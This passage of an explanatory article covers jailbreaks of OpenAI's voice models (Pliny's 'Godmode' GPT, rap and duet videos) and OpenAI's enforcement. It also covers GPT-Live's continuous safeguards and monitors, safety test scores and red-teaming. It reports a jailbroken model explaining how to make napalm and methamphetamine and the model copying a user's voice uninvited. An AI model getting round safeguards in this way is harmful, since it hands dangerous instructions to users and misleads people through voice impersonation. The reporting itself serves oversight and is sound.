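OpenAI's usage policies already banned circumventing safeguards. OpenAI restated this in the GPT-4o system card, where it also said that it monitors use. Pliny's rap looks like a plain violation. Smith's duet is a less clear case, since he says he didn't set out to make the model sing.

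OpenAI could act quickly. On 29 May 2024, Pliny published "Godmode", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and shares with others. Pliny's instructions included a jailbreak, so visitors didn't need any skill to use it. Godmode swore and explained how to make napalm and methamphetamine. OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT website within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), but didn't answer Futurism's questions about how the jailbreak worked.

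Godmode was easier for OpenAI to deal with than the voice videos. It was on OpenAI's own website, it gave every visitor a working jailbreak, and some of its answers were dangerous. The September videos were on social media, so OpenAI couldn't delete them itself and would have had to change the model or its filters to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also had less reason to act quickly over a Beatles song than over dangerous answers. Deleting Godmode didn't make GPT-4o itself any harder to jailbreak, and Pliny got it to rap four months later.

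OpenAI also reportedly banned Pliny's account later and then restored it. Even if this is true, the ban may not have been a response to the voice videos, because Pliny had also been publishing jailbreaks of OpenAI's text models.

### "Restrictions seem to increase daily"

Many users complained instead that Advanced Voice Mode refused too much. Willison complained mildly, and only about the ban on singing. He reported the lock on the model's voice without objecting to it.

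Users on OpenAI's forum were angrier. In the thread *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*, one wrote that restrictions seemed to grow daily and that a "Russian mob accent" that used to work was now "completely blocked". The same user accused OpenAI of false advertising because the product didn't match the demonstrations from the spring. Another called the new mode a "massive downgrade", more restricted than the old one, and wanted to choose between them.

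The lost mob accent is weak evidence that OpenAI tightened the rules after the launch. The model doesn't respond the same way every time, and a month after the launch Willison still got it to use a thick Russian accent for his pelican. A mobster is also an ethnic stereotype, so the model might refuse to play one but still perform other accents.

Two other posts in the thread suggest that the limits were sometimes too loose. One user asked the model to put a "beep" in the wrong places in ordinary stories to make them sound naughty. At first it said the word, but after a few repetitions it produced a tone. In Smith's game, the model also shifted gradually from speech to another kind of sound.

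The second post is more worrying. A user reported that one of the model's replies ended with what sounded like the user's own voice saying "Yeah, it really is", which they had never said. They heard it again when they replayed the message. This closely resembles the "No!" recording from OpenAI's testing. If the user was right, the voice classifier missed a copied voice in the released product, despite its perfect recall in OpenAI's internal tests. But this is one person's account, and it is hard for a classifier or a startled listener to identify a voice from so few words.

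### Accents, singing and the Model Spec

OpenAI continued to promote accents. A 2025 OpenAI release note, copied on Time.Graphics, mentions "improved accents" in Advanced Voice Mode. VentureBeat's *In crowded voice AI market, OpenAI bets on instruction following* reports that gpt-realtime, a voice model for developers, could follow instructions such as "speak emphatically in a French accent".

The ability could also get worse from one version to the next. In *GPT-Realtime 1.5* (2026), a developer building a tool to train receptionists with virtual hotel guests who had different accents complained that the accents were "almost entirely gone" from the new version. The developer saw this as a drop in quality, and there is no sign that a new rule caused it. But users can't easily tell a deliberate restriction from a side effect of retraining, which is another reason not to conclude much from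 the missing Russian mobster.

In the 2025 release note, OpenAI also warned that Advanced Voice Mode still had rare hallucinations that produced "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". OpenAI didn't explain in the note whether its music filter had missed these sounds or the company had relaxed the filter by then.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out general rules for how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced an updated version, it said that the guidance on style applies to voice conversations as well as written answers, and that the section on limits was meant to cover every reason it had for wanting a model to refuse a request. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. The restrictions on singing and celebrity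 impressions fit the goal of protecting the company better than the goal of preventing serious harm to people. Two weeks after that version appeared, the Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics.

By October 2026, OpenAI was advertising "more natural accents across languages". That month's entries in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) don't mention singing or impressions, so it's unclear whether the ban Pliny extracted in 2024 still exists in some form.

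### GPT-Live

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began replacing Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live as the default voice in ChatGPT, though users could still select the old mode. Paying users got GPT-Live-1, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. Willison, who had tried GPT-Live for a few weeks before its release, noted that the old mode was based on a "GPT-4o era model". By OpenAI's count, more than 150 million people a week were by then talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

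Advanced Voice Mode treated a silence as the end of the user's turn and then replied. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause or interrupt. When a question needs research or longer reasoning, it passes the work to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result arrives. This brings back part of the old chained design, in which a text model wrote the answers. It also helps safety, because the text model's own safety training applies to that work.

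According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safeguards also run continuously, checking both what the user says and what the model generates. If they detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the conversation.

Advanced Voice Mode could already cut off a reply in the wrong voice. Checking the model's output more broadly may be a bigger change, because it could catch explicit words that the model supplies itself, as the model may have done in the "WAP" video. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the new checks process the sound or only a transcript, which partly determines whether they would stop a similar performance.

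OpenAI now describes its enforcement more specifically than it did in 2024, at least for biological and chemical dangers. Automated monitors can end a call or degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it, and OpenAI takes action against individual users where it considers this necessary. For other kinds of misuse, it says that GPT-Live gets the same monitoring, review and enforcement as its text models.

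### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's 2024 tests used synthetic speech. For GPT-Live, the company also built a test from recordings of voice conversations that users had agreed to share, after removing personal information. For a second test, it wrote difficult requests based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table gives the results for the full-size models, where higher scores mean safer answers.

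| Category | Users' prompts: AVM | Users' prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: AVM | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
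| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The scores for illicit behaviour are the most relevant to jailbreaks. If the scores are shares of safe answers, Advanced Voice Mode gave unsafe answers to 26% of users' prompts and 37% of synthetic ones, while GPT-Live-1 gave them to 3% of each.

OpenAI warns that neither set of scores reflects how often the models go wrong in normal use, so Advanced Voice Mode did not necessarily mishandle a quarter of all such requests. OpenAI built each category of the first test around cases in which the old models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It concentrated the synthetic test on areas where it thought its existing models were weakest.

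Choosing prompts this way also favours the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle a different, random 5% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model got wrong, and that model repeats its mistakes, it will score zero while the second scores 95%. OpenAI's selection was evidently much less extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.96 in two categories, but the same effect may explain some of GPT-Live's lead. The synthetic test is less affected because OpenAI targeted weak areas there, not individual prompts that had already gone badly.

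GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance with users' prompts (0.82 against 0.88), even though it had the advantage of a test built around its predecessor's failures. OpenAI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't judge how large a real decline the test could have missed.

OpenAI has a plausible explanation for the more impressive gains on synthetic prompts. A written test case usually makes its danger clear, while real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing. OpenAI writes that strong results on the synthetic test show that safety training carries over to clear spoken risks, but may not predict how the model behaves with real users. Smith's duet is a good example of the harder kind of conversation, because there may have been no single line in his game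 that looked like an attempt to break a rule.

The scores also don't show how safe the model was in September 2024. OpenAI used the latest version of each older model for comparison, so the Advanced Voice Mode in the table had gone through nearly two years of updates. Scores below those in the 2024 system card don't mean that it had become less safe, because the questions were different. GPT-Live could also use its text model during the tests, so some of its safe answers may be due to that model.

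### Voices, music and watermarks

Red teamers also tested GPT-Live for impersonation, speaker identification and vulnerability to altered audio. They worked without the system's external safeguards, starting with a version that had no safety training and continuing for two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. OpenAI reports that the model followed policy "by default" in areas including voice cloning and impersonation, so the company concentrated on problems such as sexual content and self-harm.

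That would be a notable change from GPT-4o, which could copy a user's voice by accident. But OpenAI publishes no numbers for impersonation. It also doesn't say whether the tests covered only copies of a real person's voice or also a preset voice performing in a celebrity's style, which Pliny claimed to have achieved. OpenAI promises safeguards against imitating a real person's voice in its announcement, but that could mean either.

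The GPT-Live system card covers how the model handles questions about self-harm but gives no results on singing or copyrighted music, so it doesn't show whether the model would sing along to "Eleanor Rigby".

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to supported audio from GPT-Live. OpenAI's public verification tool checks files for the watermark, and developers can build the check into their own products. A watermark can't stop a jailbreak, but it could help show that a suspicious recording came from ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover how well the signal survives when someone films a phone playing the audio in a room, possibly with live singing and guitar over it.

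OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip in ChatGPT on 15 October, with new voices for several languages. According to the Taiwanese newspaper report *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (自由時報, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on 19 November. The new model has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so the July scores apply only to the first version.

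Developers have more control over the voice than ChatGPT users do. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they can set its tone, pace and style through the system prompt and connect it to telephone lines. They can also request a custom voice, but only through OpenAI's sales team, which handles eligibility questions.
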